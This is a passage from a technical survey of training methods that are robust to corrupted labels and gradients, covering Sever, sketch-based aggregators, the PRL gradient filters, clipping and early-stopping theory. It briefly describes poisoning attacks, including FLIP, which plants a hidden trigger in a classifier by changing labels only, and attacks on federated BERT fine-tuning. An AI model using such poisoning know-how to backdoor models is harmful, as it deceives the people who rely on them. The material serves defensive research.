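Prasad and colleagues instead estimate the mean gradient robustly at every step. Their estimator splits the space of gradients into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It takes the ordinary mean in the low-variance half, where corrupted points can shift it only a little, and repeats the procedure in the other half until one dimension is left. Their theory covers convex losses and a weaker adversary than Sever's, under which each example independently has probability ε of coming from an arbitrary other distribution.

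In one experiment, they flipped the labels of one class among the outliers and made those outliers' inputs much larger. As the dimension grew, ordinary logistic regression came to misclassify nearly every test point, while the robust version's error grew only in proportion to ε.

Filtering at every step is slower than Sever but requires weaker assumptions about the data, because the set of good examples may differ between parameter settings. According to the Washington lecture, it is still an open question whether Sever always needs only a small number of training rounds, polylogarithmic in the problem size.

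Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found the best possible guarantee for convex losses under general corruption. Let D be the diameter of the allowed parameter region. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's loss on new clean data exceeds the minimum by at most the order of

Dσ√ε + Dσ√(d/n),

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. The √ε is unavoidable because clean data with variance σ² may include a fraction ε of points at distance σ/√ε, all on one side. These points shift the mean by σ√ε, and nobody can tell whether an adversary planted them. The algorithm estimates gradients only at the points of a fine grid in parameter space and uses the nearest grid point at each step. The proof then has to control only finitely many points, and the smoothness of the average loss covers the rest.

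The other term becomes as small as the corruption term only when n is about d/ε. For the 1.6-million-parameter Inception network at ε = 0.1, that would be 16 million images, while CIFAR10 has 50,000. The formula does not strictly apply because the network's loss isn't convex, but Sever's assumptions are no easier to meet. Gao and colleagues found an error in the original calculation of how many examples guarantee that those assumptions hold, and the corrected number is also at least on the order of d/ε.

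Later work has extended the convex theory. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm with O(√ε) error for learning that must also be robust to a shift in the data distribution. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) combines Prasad and colleagues' estimator with accelerated descent, which carries momentum from earlier steps. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) treats training on unreliable machines as descent with a biased gradient. It shows that measuring the spread of clean gradients in the worst direction, instead of summing over all directions, can reduce the error by a factor of √d.

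*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses SGD that skips examples with large losses. It assumes that the right parameters fit every clean example exactly and that the loss is strongly convex on every large enough subset of clean examples.

Of these results, the closest to a neural network concerns a single unit. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) studies models that apply a non-linear function to one weighted sum of the inputs. The loss is convex near the true weights, though not overall. If ε is small, a rough first estimate lands in that convex region, and a constant number of robust gradient steps then completes the estimate, using about d/ε examples per step. No comparable region is known for a deep network.

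### The size of the gradient matrix

The gradient matrix also takes a lot of memory. At 4 bytes per number, it fills 240 gigabytes for 60,000 examples and a million parameters, and 200 terabytes for 50,000 examples and a billion parameters. Liu and colleagues, whose networks had millions of parameters, concluded in 2021 that Sever could not run on deep networks with the hardware of the time.

In principle, a program can find the top singular vector without storing the matrix. The standard method, power iteration, starts from a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose. The program can recompute the gradients for each multiplication, but this requires more passes over the data in every round of filtering.

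Another way to reduce the memory needed is to filter within mini-batches. A batch of 128 needs about half a gigabyte for a model with a million parameters, but 512 gigabytes for one with a billion. The program must also compute each example's gradient separately, which ordinary training avoids. Liu and colleagues note that this is slow and conflicts with batch normalisation, a common network component that makes each example's output depend on the rest of its batch.

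### Filtering compressed gradients

Random projection shrinks the matrix by multiplying each gradient by a suitable random matrix, which gives a much shorter vector called a sketch. With high probability, the distances between sketches are close to those between the original gradients. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses sketches in a filter named RandEigen. The filter finds the direction in which the sketches vary most, uses it to decide which gradients to remove, and averages the remaining gradients at full length. It stops removing gradients when the largest variance settles or too few gradients remain, so the user doesn't need to know how much clean gradients vary.

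With their settings, a billion-parameter gradient shrinks to about 2,100 numbers, and 50,000 sketches take about 0.4 gigabytes instead of 200 terabytes.

Their theorem is weaker than Sever's. It assumes ε is at most 1/12 and bounds only the expected error, by √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the standard deviation of clean gradients in their most variable direction. At ε = 0.05 that factor is 188, and it grows as corruption becomes rarer. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it is far too loose to explain how well the method works in tests.

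Most of those tests use federated learning, in which machines called clients compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, on a sentiment task with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Under the HiDRA attack, accuracy was 92.66% with RandEigen and 43.66% with an older spectral filter. To save memory, the older filter splits gradients into pieces of 1,000 coordinates and filters each piece separately. The dimension-free bound then no longer holds, and HiDRA exploits this. When there was no attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

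Aggregating 20 client gradients is a much smaller problem than aggregating 50,000 gradients from single examples, but averaging within each client hides scattered label errors. If 1% of labels are wrong and each client averages over 100 examples, an adversary can put one wrong label in every client's data. A theorem that assumes a limited number of corrupted clients then no longer applies, even though each average is only slightly off. Lee and colleagues also tested two poisoning attacks on ordinary centralised training with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where RandEigen cut the attacks' success rate from over 85% to below 5%.

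Projection also has drawbacks. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) points out that it mixes all the coordinates, which destroys the information that coordinate-wise defences rely on. The random matrix can also be larger than the data it compresses. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) consider a dense matrix that halves the number of entries in the gradient of ResNet-18, a standard image network, and put its memory at 37 terabytes. They instead multiply each layer's gradient by a small random matrix on each side, which reduces peak memory to 92.5 megabytes. Their convergence theorem covers the dense version, but the layered version needs further conditions.

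Shestakov and colleagues also replace the spectral filter. Their server holds some trusted data and weights each machine by how well its sketch agrees with the gradient on that data. The method can tolerate a majority of malicious machines, though it then converges more slowly. Any mismatch between the trusted data and the honest machines' data leaves an error that further training doesn't remove. The learner in the corruption game also has no trusted data.

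All these sketching methods assume that an adversary may change gradients in any way. When only labels are wrong, a filter can use much less computation by working with the output-layer gradient, which has just ten numbers per image on CIFAR10.

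## Dropping examples by their gradient at the output layer

A network that sorts images into ten classes computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Liu and colleagues split each example's gradient at the raw scores:

gradient = αW.

Here α is the output-layer gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, and W is the Jacobian, the derivative of the scores with respect to the parameters. A label affects only α. In a network with ten scores and a million parameters, α has ten entries and W has ten million.

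With the cross-entropy loss, α = p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 at the given label and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, the network assigns probability 0.7 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog", and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other classes. With the label "cat", α has length 0.36. If someone changes the label to "dog", the length rises to 1.06. An unusually long α can therefore be a sign of a harmful label.

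### The filter

The main algorithm, PRL(L), changes ordinary training in one place:

1. Draw a random batch and compute the network's predictions.
2. For each example, compute the length of p − y. (For regression, this is the distance between the predicted and the given values.)
3. Drop the fraction ε of the batch with the largest lengths.
4. Average the gradients of the remaining examples and take a step.

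The filter is reapplied to every batch, so it never discards an example permanently. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, and α has length 0.95 whatever the label. Liu and colleagues therefore drop no examples at first and raise the dropped fraction to ε over the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

A companion algorithm, PRL(G), ranks examples by the length of their whole gradient, so it also covers corrupted inputs. It must compute every example's gradient separately, and the general bound on its error grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

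### The error bound

Two quantities, J and B, limit the damage. J is an assumed upper bound on the norm of every Jacobian, so an example's gradient is at most J times as long as its α. B is the largest length of α among clean examples, meaning all examples in the batch with their original labels, including those whose labels the adversary later changed.

If at most a fraction ε of the batch has wrong labels, every mislabeled example the filter keeps has an α no longer than B. The filter drops as many examples as there can be wrong labels, so if it keeps a mislabeled example, it must have dropped a correctly labeled one. The dropped example's α is at least as long as the kept one's, and its length is at most B.

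The proof then compares the average gradient of the kept examples with the average gradient of the whole batch under its original labels. Liu and colleagues sort the examples into four groups. In the worst case, the filter drops only correctly labeled examples and keeps every mislabeled one. For a batch of m examples, each group can then contribute the following to the error, in multiples of JB.

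| Group | Number | Weight of each example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, kept | (1 − 2ε)m | 1/((1 − ε)m) − 1/m | ε(1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) |
| Correct labels, dropped | εm | 1/m | ε |
| Missing originals of the changed examples | εm | 1/m | ε |
| Wrong labels, kept | εm | 1/((1 − ε)m) | ε/(1 − ε) |

The kept correct examples contribute to the error because they count for slightly more than their share. The top and bottom rows add up to 2ε, so the total error is at most 4εJB. For a batch of 100 with ε = 0.1, the rows are 0.089, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.111, for a total of 0.4. Descent with a biased gradient then leads to a point where the clean gradient is of the order of 4εJB.

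A filter that caught every wrong label would still leave an error of up to 2εJB, because nobody knows what gradients the changed examples should have had.

Liu and colleagues present the bound as an improvement on Sever, whose error is proportional to √ε. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the Jacobian's norm is at most J and the length of α is at most B, so that no clean gradient is longer than JB. This excludes the rare, very long clean gradients that make √ε unavoidable in Sever's setting. Under the same assumptions, the four-group argument also gives 4εJB for PRL(G), even if the adversary changes inputs. The bounds on the Jacobian and α together imply a uniform bound on the gradient, which Liu and colleagues call too strong an assumption for general corruption. The main gain from restricting the adversary to labels is speed. In their test on CIFAR10, an epoch took 37 seconds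 with standard training, 55 with PRL(L) and 146 with PRL(G).

### Dropping by loss instead

Many practical methods drop the examples with the largest loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the given label, but the length of α also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose the given label has probability 0.1. If the remaining 0.9 is spread evenly over nine classes, α has length 0.95. If it all goes to one other class, the length is 1.27. The loss is 2.30 in both cases, but the gradient filter drops the second example sooner because the network predicts a different label with high confidence.

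Ranking examples by gradient can give a quite different order from ranking them by loss. The gradient filter would drop an example whose label has probability 0.29, with the rest on one other class, before an example whose label has probability 0.05, with the rest spread over many classes. A loss filter would drop the second example first. The two rankings are identical when there are only two classes and in regression with squared error.

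With cross-entropy, the worst case for a loss filter is only slightly worse than for a gradient filter, although Liu and colleagues argue that a wrong label that gets past a loss filter can still do a lot of damage and one that gets past a gradient filter cannot. A wrong label that survives a loss filter has at least as high a probability as some correct label that the filter dropped. With ten classes, its α is then at most 1.34B. Putting that into the four-group argument raises the bound at ε = 0.1 from 0.40JB to 0.44JB. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer either filter, and the case for the gradient has to come from experiments.

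### The experiments

The most dramatic results are for regression. Liu and colleagues predicted the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and corrupted between 10% and 40% of the positions in the training set. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse.

In one test, a random linear function of the image features generated the false positions. With 40% of the labels corrupted this way, standard training had an R² of −32.2. The Huber loss, a classical method that limits the influence of large errors, reached −2.5, and PRL(L) reached 0.85. When the corruption instead swapped landmarks, for example by labeling the mouth's position as an eye's, standard training reached 0.56 and PRL(L) reached 0.87.

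PRL(G) did about as well as PRL(L) on these tests, which surprised Liu and colleagues. They suggest this was because the network was shallow and its gradients may have been bounded by a small constant. The task was also easier than training a deep network from scratch on bad labels, because the image features came from another network trained on clean labels. Only a three-layer network on top of it learned from the corrupted labels.

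For classification, they trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They changed labels either to a random wrong class or, in "pair flips", to one fixed wrong class for each true class, such as "dog" for cats. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images, averaged over the last ten epochs. Co-teaching trains two networks that select small-loss examples for each other. The method in the last column also trains two networks this way, but they select examples by output-layer gradient.

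| Changed labels | Standard | One network, by loss | One network, by gradient | Co-teaching | Two networks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 50% random | 44.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR10, 70% random | 24.1 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR10, 25% pair flips | 68.3 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR10, 45% pair flips | 48.1 | 59.0 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR100, 45% pair flips | 27.7 | 27.6 | 33.3 | 29.7 | 34.4 |

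For a single network, choosing examples by gradient beat choosing them by loss in every test. On CIFAR10, the gain was about two points for random label changes and more than twelve for 45% pair flips. For two networks, the gain over co-teaching, which chooses by loss, was at most about two points on CIFAR10. Co-teaching therefore achieves most of what the gradient filter does on that data set, although it has no theorem to support it. On CIFAR100 the gain was larger, at nearly five points for 45% pair flips.

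The gap between PRL(L) and PRL(G) did appear in ResNet-32, a deeper, standard image network. On CIFAR10 with 50% random label changes, PRL(L) clearly outperformed PRL(G). Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, improved PRL(L) further but not PRL(G).

### What the bound adds for classification

Liu and colleagues' general theorem has an extra factor of √q, where q is the number of outputs. Taken literally, the theorem implies that learning 10,000 classes with 10% wrong labels is harder than learning 100 classes with 80% wrong labels. They point out that the factor disappears with cross-entropy, because the length of p − y is at most √2 regardless of the number of classes.

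But the same limit applies to the adversary, and Liu and colleagues do not work out the consequences. Changing a label from y to y′ changes α from p − y to p − y′, which is always a distance of √2. If a fraction ε of the batch has wrong labels, the average gradient with no filter is therefore off by at most √2εJ. The filter's bound of 4εJB is smaller only when B is below √2/4, or about 0.35.

This condition is hard to meet. α is shorter than 0.35 only when the correct label has a probability above 0.75, assuming the rest of the probability is all on one other class. The condition must hold for every example in the batch, so the network must confidently predict the correct label even for examples that are mislabeled. At the start of training, when B is about 0.95, the bound with the filter is 2.7 times the bound without it.

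Liu and colleagues treat B as a constant and argue that overparameterised networks keep it small. Such networks can fit the labels they are given, but fitting a wrong label makes the α for the original label longer. B is therefore small only if the network is already robust to the corruption.

The filter has a clear advantage in regression, where labels can be arbitrarily large. A single corrupted label can move an unfiltered average as far as the adversary likes, while the filter's bound doesn't change. The CelebA results fit this, since standard training collapsed and training with the filter didn't. For classification, the best defense of the filter is that its 4εJB bound covers the worst case in all four groups at once. If the filter catches every wrong label, the bound falls to 2εJB, which is better than using no filter whenever B is below 0.71. The CIFAR results suggest that the filter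 does far better than its worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether any method can improve on an error proportional to ε, but an example shows that none can without further assumptions. The last layer of most networks contains one adjustable offset per class, and the derivative of the loss with respect to these offsets is p − y. Suppose a tenth of the training images (ε = 0.1) are labelled "dog", and they are either really dogs or cats that an adversary has relabelled. The data are identical in the two cases, but the clean gradients differ by √2ε in the offsets alone. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least half of that, about 0.7ε, in one of the cases. A small B would exclude this example, since no prediction can be close to both "cat" and "dog".

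### A small gradient is compatible with memorisation

A stationarity guarantee of order ε cannot rule out a network that has memorised every label in its training set, right and wrong, which is the outcome the filter is meant to prevent. In such a network, correctly labelled examples have p = y and contribute nothing to the clean gradient. Each wrongly labelled example contributes an α of length √2, because the network confidently predicts the wrong class. The clean gradient is therefore at most √2εJ. Since B equals √2 at this point, the guarantee allows a gradient of up to 4√2εJ, four times as large.

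The attack described earlier, which relabels every cat in CIFAR10 as a dog, causes one version of this failure. Because no cats are labelled correctly, the network learns to classify them as dogs. The cat images' output-layer gradients then shrink towards zero, so the filter drops other images instead. The clean gradient still meets the guarantee, even though the network misclassifies every cat.

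No other method that sees only these data could do better in this case. Scattered wrong labels are different, because the correctly labelled images around them do contradict them. If the network still predicts "cat" for a cat labelled "dog", that example has a long α and the filter drops it. The network is then not trained to memorise the wrong label, so the filter can keep dropping the example. But once the network has memorised a wrong label, the example has a short α and the filter keeps it. Which state a network ends up in depends on what it learns first, and the theorem does not account for that. In the CIFAR10 tests with 45% pair flips, the filtered networks were still more than 20 points above standard training at the end, so they had evidently not memorised most of the wrong labels.

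Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested how well various scores separate wrong labels from right ones once a network has memorised its training labels. They fine-tuned two pretrained image networks on CIFAR10 with labels from human annotators, 40.2% of them wrong, until the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUCs for the loss and the gradient length both fell to between 0.73 and 0.76.

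The pattern of the gradient was far more informative, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96. Dividing each example's gradient by its total size leaves only this pattern, which is how strongly the example pushes on each parameter relative to the others. A cat labelled "dog" activates the parts of the network that respond to cats but receives the error signal for a dog, so its pattern matches neither class. The method flags an image if its pattern fits better under a different label. Retraining without the flagged examples improved test accuracy in all 22 image settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 points on average.

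This suggests a remedy for a filter that has failed, though it needs information from the Jacobian that PRL(L) leaves out to save time. Checking 5,000 images took 14 to 27 seconds on one graphics processor, which is fast enough for an occasional audit. Li, Fan and colleagues also found that the loss and similar scores worked well after two epochs, before the network had fitted many wrong labels. That supports filtering from early in training, as PRL(L) does.

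### Corruption that varies between batches

The corruption rate ε applies to the whole training set, but the filter works on one batch at a time. At ε = 0.45, a random batch of 128 contains 57.6 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The filter drops 57 or 58 examples, so about half of all batches contain more wrong labels than it can drop. In those batches, a mislabeled example with an α longer than B may remain, but the proof of convergence requires the bound to hold in every batch.

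One remedy is for the filter to drop a fraction τ larger than ε. The four-group argument then bounds the error by 2(τ + ε)JB, provided τ + ε is at most 1. With τ = 0.55 and ε = 0.45, the bound rises from 1.8JB to 2.0JB, but only about one batch in a hundred contains more wrong labels than the filter drops.

Liu and colleagues found that overstating ε usually helps, which they attribute to variation between batches. With two filtered networks and 45% pair flips on CIFAR10, accuracy was 73.8% at the true rate, 79.4% when they overstated it by ten percentage points, and 65.1% when they understated it by ten. Overstating by ten points helped in five of their six settings. The exception was CIFAR10 with 70% random changes, where dropping 80% of every batch reduced accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%.

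They tested this only at corruption rates of 45% or more, and dropping too many examples may do more harm on cleaner data. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored examples by the length of p − y, averaged over ten training runs, to find those that matter most for learning. They could remove the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR10 without losing accuracy. A gradient filter instead removes the highest-scoring examples, which on clean data are mostly hard and informative. But Paul and colleagues found that leaving out a small group with the very highest scores improved accuracy, and that it helped more when some labels were wrong. So a filter that drops a few per cent too many examples may do no harm, but one that drops half of a clean data set probably would.

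For classification, the reply to the batch problem is fairly strong even without overstating ε, because a batch with too many wrong labels typically has only four or five extra among the 70 examples that the filter keeps, and none can have an α longer than √2. In regression, a single extra wrong label could still ruin the average. Ranking the whole training set at intervals, instead of each batch, could also avoid the problem. For CIFAR10 the output-layer gradients take up only about 2 megabytes, so the main added work would be the extra passes to compute the predictions.

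### Random flips and chosen flips

The theorem covers an adversary who knows the data and the algorithm, but none of the classification tests included one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experiments for agnostic corruption are hard to design. In their tests, they chose which labels to change at random, and in pair flips the true class determined the new label. The linear corruption on CelebA comes closest to an attack because all the false labels train the network towards the same wrong function, but nobody chose that function to evade the filter.

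*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attacker who scores possible label flips by how much they obstruct the training gradient and makes the most harmful ones. On MNIST and CIFAR10, these flips reduced test accuracy more than the same number of random flips. The researchers designed the attack for a linear classifier, but it also worked on a two-layer network.

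Wrong labels can shift the gradient's direction systematically, which counts against part of the intuition behind the filter. Liu and colleagues argue that such a shift is unlikely because, with one output, changing a label only rescales each example's gradient. But the scale factor can be negative, as in the toy cat classifier at the beginning, where a wrong label reversed the direction of an example's push. With several classes, relabelling cats as dogs pushes the output offsets in the same direction every time.

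An attacker can exploit this. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) presents FLIP, which plants a hidden trigger in an image classifier by changing only the labels. One such trigger is a faint wave pattern added to photographs of trucks. As training went on, the average gradient from FLIP's labels turned away from the clean gradient and towards the one that would teach the network the trigger. The attack doesn't need any single label to have an unusually long α, so a filter based only on length could miss it.

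The bound 4εJB doesn't rely on the argument about directions. It holds for any choice of labels, including FLIP's, as long as the assumptions about J, B and the number of wrong labels per batch hold. The main reason to want a theorem is that experimenters can't try every attack. But a hidden trigger affects very few ordinary images, so a bound on the average clean gradient is a weak defence against it. The accuracy figures for random flips are not evidence either way about how well the method defends against such triggers.

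### Clipping, and filtering words

Later researchers have adopted the score more than the theorem. Instead of dropping examples with long gradients, one can shorten the gradients. Clipping, which caps the length of the parameter gradient, does little. In Liu and colleagues' test with 45% pair flips, it gave 48.0% accuracy, the same as standard training. *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise* proves that this clipping does not in general protect a classifier against label noise, but that a variant does.

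The variant clips the derivative with respect to the predicted probability instead. For cross-entropy, this derivative has size 1/p, where p is the predicted probability of the given label. Suppose the cap is 10 and p is 0.01. Without clipping, the gradient with respect to the label's raw score has size 0.99. With clipping, its size is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.1. The clipped gradient goes to zero as p does, so the effect resembles gradually filtering out examples whose given labels have low predicted probability.

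A fixed cap is hard to choose because gradients change during training. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the cap at every step. The method fits two bell curves to the losses, treats the examples under the curve with the lower mean as correctly labeled, and sets the cap to control the size of the gradients from the presumed wrong labels relative to the rest. Averaged over five kinds of label noise on CIFAR10, accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 60.4% for a fixed cap. The guarantees cover random noise, including noise that depends on the input, but not an adversary who chooses wrong labels with losses low enough to be treated as correct.

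Researchers still use the length of p − y to detect bad labels. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) compares each example's score with the median for its given label, because networks learn some classes faster than others. The median is robust as long as most examples with a given label are labeled correctly. This condition fails if an adversary relabels every cat in CIFAR10 as a dog, because only half of the examples labeled "dog" are then dogs.

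The largest models in this line of work are language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, so every token acts as a label. *Error Norm Truncation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) skips tokens for which p − y is too long. A low probability is a poor sign of an error in text, because many sentences can continue in several ways. The length is close to 1 when the model spreads its probability over many plausible words, and rises well above 1 only when the model gives a different word high probability. When GPT2-large was trained on Wikipedia articles, skipping tokens by this score reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 25.9 to 24.3, compared with 24.6 when tokens were dropped by loss.

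They also tested English–French translation with training data in which some of the "translations" were copies of the source sentence. They measured quality by BLEU, which counts overlaps with a reference translation. When they added bad pairs amounting to 50% of the original data, standard training scored 28.6, dropping examples by loss scored 29.4, and dropping them by gradient scored 32.4. Standard training on clean data scored 36.5. At 10%, however, dropping by gradient scored 33.3, below the 34.9 for standard training.

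## Guarantees from the way wide networks train

Mathematicians can analyze the training of very wide networks closely enough to work out what the networks learn first. Under some conditions, ordinary gradient descent is robust to corrupted labels without any filter.

### The neural tangent kernel

When a small training step raises a single-output network's output at an input x′, its outputs at other inputs also rise if they depend on the parameters in a similar way. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this similarity. Its value K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs at x and x′ with respect to the parameters. With squared error, the step changes the output at x by the product of the step size, K(x, x′), and the gap between the label and the output at x′.

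In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the parameters change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed formula and stays constant during training. Training then becomes a linear process that researchers can calculate, so they also use the kernel to certify single predictions.

Let H be the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. The vector of gaps between labels and outputs is a sum of components along the eigenvectors of H, which are patterns of values across the training set. Each training step multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − (step size) × λ, so components with large eigenvalues shrink fastest. Eigenvalues are large for patterns that give similar values to many similar inputs, and small for patterns that give different values to nearly identical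 inputs.

A training set might contain 100 nearly identical photographs of cats, with 20 of the labels changed from +1 ("cat") to −1 ("dog"). If the kernel is 1 between a photograph and itself and 0.99 between any two different photographs, one eigenvector gives all 100 the same value and has eigenvalue 99.01. The other 99 eigenvalues are 0.01. The average label is 0.6, so each label is a shared 0.6 plus a remainder, which is +0.4 for a correct label and −1.6 for a wrong one.

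If the outputs start at zero and the step size is 0.005, the network learns 99.9% of the shared part and 0.05% of the remainder in ten steps. Its output is then about 0.6 on all 100 photographs, so it classifies every one as a cat, including the 20 labelled "dog". The outputs on those 20 fall below zero only around step 9,400. If training stops well before then, the network classifies the 20 mislabelled photographs correctly.

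Real labels show the same contrast. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the true labels for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels did not. This explains why networks take longer to fit random labels. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) also reports that correct labels align with these eigenvectors much more than false ones do. But a network learns a wrong label as quickly as a correct one if an adversary assigns it to a large group of similar images, such as every cat in CIFAR10.

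Arora and colleagues also bound the error on new data of a very wide two-layer network that has fitted all its labels. The bound is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), where y is the list of labels. It grows large when y has sizable components along eigenvectors of H with small eigenvalues. For the 100 cats, the bound is 0.14 if all the labels are correct and 11.3 if 20 are wrong, which is uninformative. The kernel analysis therefore supports stopping early but gives no assurance about a network trained to the end.

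These theorems also require extremely wide networks. Arora and colleagues build on a convergence theorem that requires at least on the order of n⁶ hidden units for n training examples, which is about 10²⁸ for CIFAR10's 50,000 images.

### Early stopping on clustered data

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) turned the cat calculation into a theorem for networks of finite width. They assume that the inputs have length 1 and fall into K tight clusters of similar size. All inputs in a cluster have the same true label, but several clusters may belong to one class, so a flat boundary need not separate the classes. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and those of different classes differ by at least δ. An adversary may change up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster.

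The network has one hidden layer and learns by gradient descent on squared error from a random start. If ρ is at most δ/8, then after at most on the order of K steps, the network correctly classifies every input within the clusters' radius of a centre, including the training inputs with wrong labels. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, the gap δ is 2 and the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels per cluster, so it covers the 20 wrong labels among the 100 cats.

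With ten evenly spaced classes, the gap is 2/9 and the allowance falls to 2.8%. The allowance is this small partly because the theorem places the classes on a line, where a few labels from the far end can pull a cluster's average past a neighbouring class.

The required width depends on the number of clusters, K, not on the number of examples, n. If the network can easily tell the cluster centres apart, the required number of hidden units is on the order of K²‖C‖⁴, where ‖C‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix of centres. This product lies between K² and K⁴. For 50 clusters, that is between 2,500 and about 6 million units, ignoring constants, which is far below n⁶.

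The saving comes from assuming that the clusters are tight. Their radius can be at most on the order of δ/K², or less if some centres are hard to tell apart. For inputs of length 1, with 50 clusters and two classes, this limit is 0.0008 times a constant. Photographs of different cats, compared pixel by pixel, are much farther apart than that.

Memorisation takes so long because the parameters must move far from their starting point. By a second theorem, giving two nearby inputs labels that differ by δ requires a move at least on the order of δ divided by the distance between the inputs. Learning the clusters' true labels requires a move of only about √K when the centres are fixed and distinct. Li and colleagues suggest penalising the distance from the starting point as an alternative to early stopping.

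#### Experiments with early stopping

The experiments show the effect well beyond the theorem's conditions. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on MNIST after replacing some of the labels with random ones. With 50% corruption and early stopping, the network still predicted the true labels of nearly all the training images. After 200 epochs, it had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly, and its accuracy on test images had dropped.

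They also generated 400 points in two clusters of radius 0.5, far wider than the theorem allows, and replaced 30% of the labels at random, which made about 15% of all labels wrong. A network with 1,000 hidden units learned to classify the points accurately within the first few iterations. The losses on correctly labeled and mislabeled points were clearly separate at iteration 80 but overlapped by iteration 4,500.

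On CIFAR10, with a deeper network, the two groups of losses were roughly separate at 30% corruption and overlapped more at 50%. For 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values of the Jacobian exceeded a tenth of the largest. This supports the assumption that a few shared directions dominate training, even if the clusters are not tight. However, the wrong labels in all of these tests were random.

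#### Spending the budget on one cluster

The theorem's definition of a corrupted data set limits the corruption in each cluster, and without this limit the conclusion is false. Suppose 5,000 images form 50 clusters of 100, with two classes labeled 1 and −1. The theorem guarantees no errors even if 25 labels are wrong in every cluster, or 1,250 in total. But if an adversary instead changes 51 labels in a single cluster from class 1, about 1% of all labels, that cluster's average label moves from 1 to −0.02. The network then learns the wrong class for the whole cluster, which is 2% of inputs.

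That damage is close to the 2ε that no deterministic classifier can avoid in general. With two classes and identical inputs within each cluster, training would amount to a majority vote, as in the bit-counting example, so the risk would be at most about 2ε. Li and colleagues do not prove this bound, but it suggests that dropping the per-cluster limit would raise average error only modestly.

It is much worse for anyone who depends on a rare kind of input. In a data set of 50,000 images, 51 wrong labels are only 0.1%, but they can still be the majority in a cluster of 100. The theorem excludes clusters that small by requiring all clusters to have similar sizes.

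### One hidden layer and adversarial labels

*Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) does not assume clustered data, and it lets the adversary concentrate its label flips on particular inputs. The adversary flips each label with a probability that may depend on the input in any way, and only the average flip probability is limited. Let OPT be the error of the best halfspace, measured against the labels after flipping. If a halfspace gives the correct labels, OPT is at most the average flip probability. The adversary must fix the probabilities before the training set is drawn, so it is somewhat weaker than the adversary in the corruption game.

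The network has one hidden layer of any width, any starting parameters for that layer, and leaky ReLU units. Such a unit passes on a positive sum unchanged and multiplies a negative one by a small number, the leak. Training is SGD that uses each example once. The guarantee depends on how the inputs lie around the best halfspace's boundary:

- If every input is at least a distance γ from the boundary, the error is on the order of OPT/γ, up to logarithms.
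- If inputs may lie close to the boundary but do not pile up there, as with Gaussian and other log-concave inputs, the error is on the order of √OPT, up to logarithms.

The proof compares the length of the network's parameter vector with how far that vector extends towards the best halfspace. As long as the network's average error, measured by a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, is well above the noise level, each step moves the parameters towards the halfspace by at least a fixed amount on average. After T steps, this progress is at least proportional to T, while the length grows only in proportion to √T. A vector cannot extend further in any direction than its own length, so the error cannot stay well above the noise level for long. The theorem does not identify the step at which the error is low, so in practice the user would choose one with held-out data.

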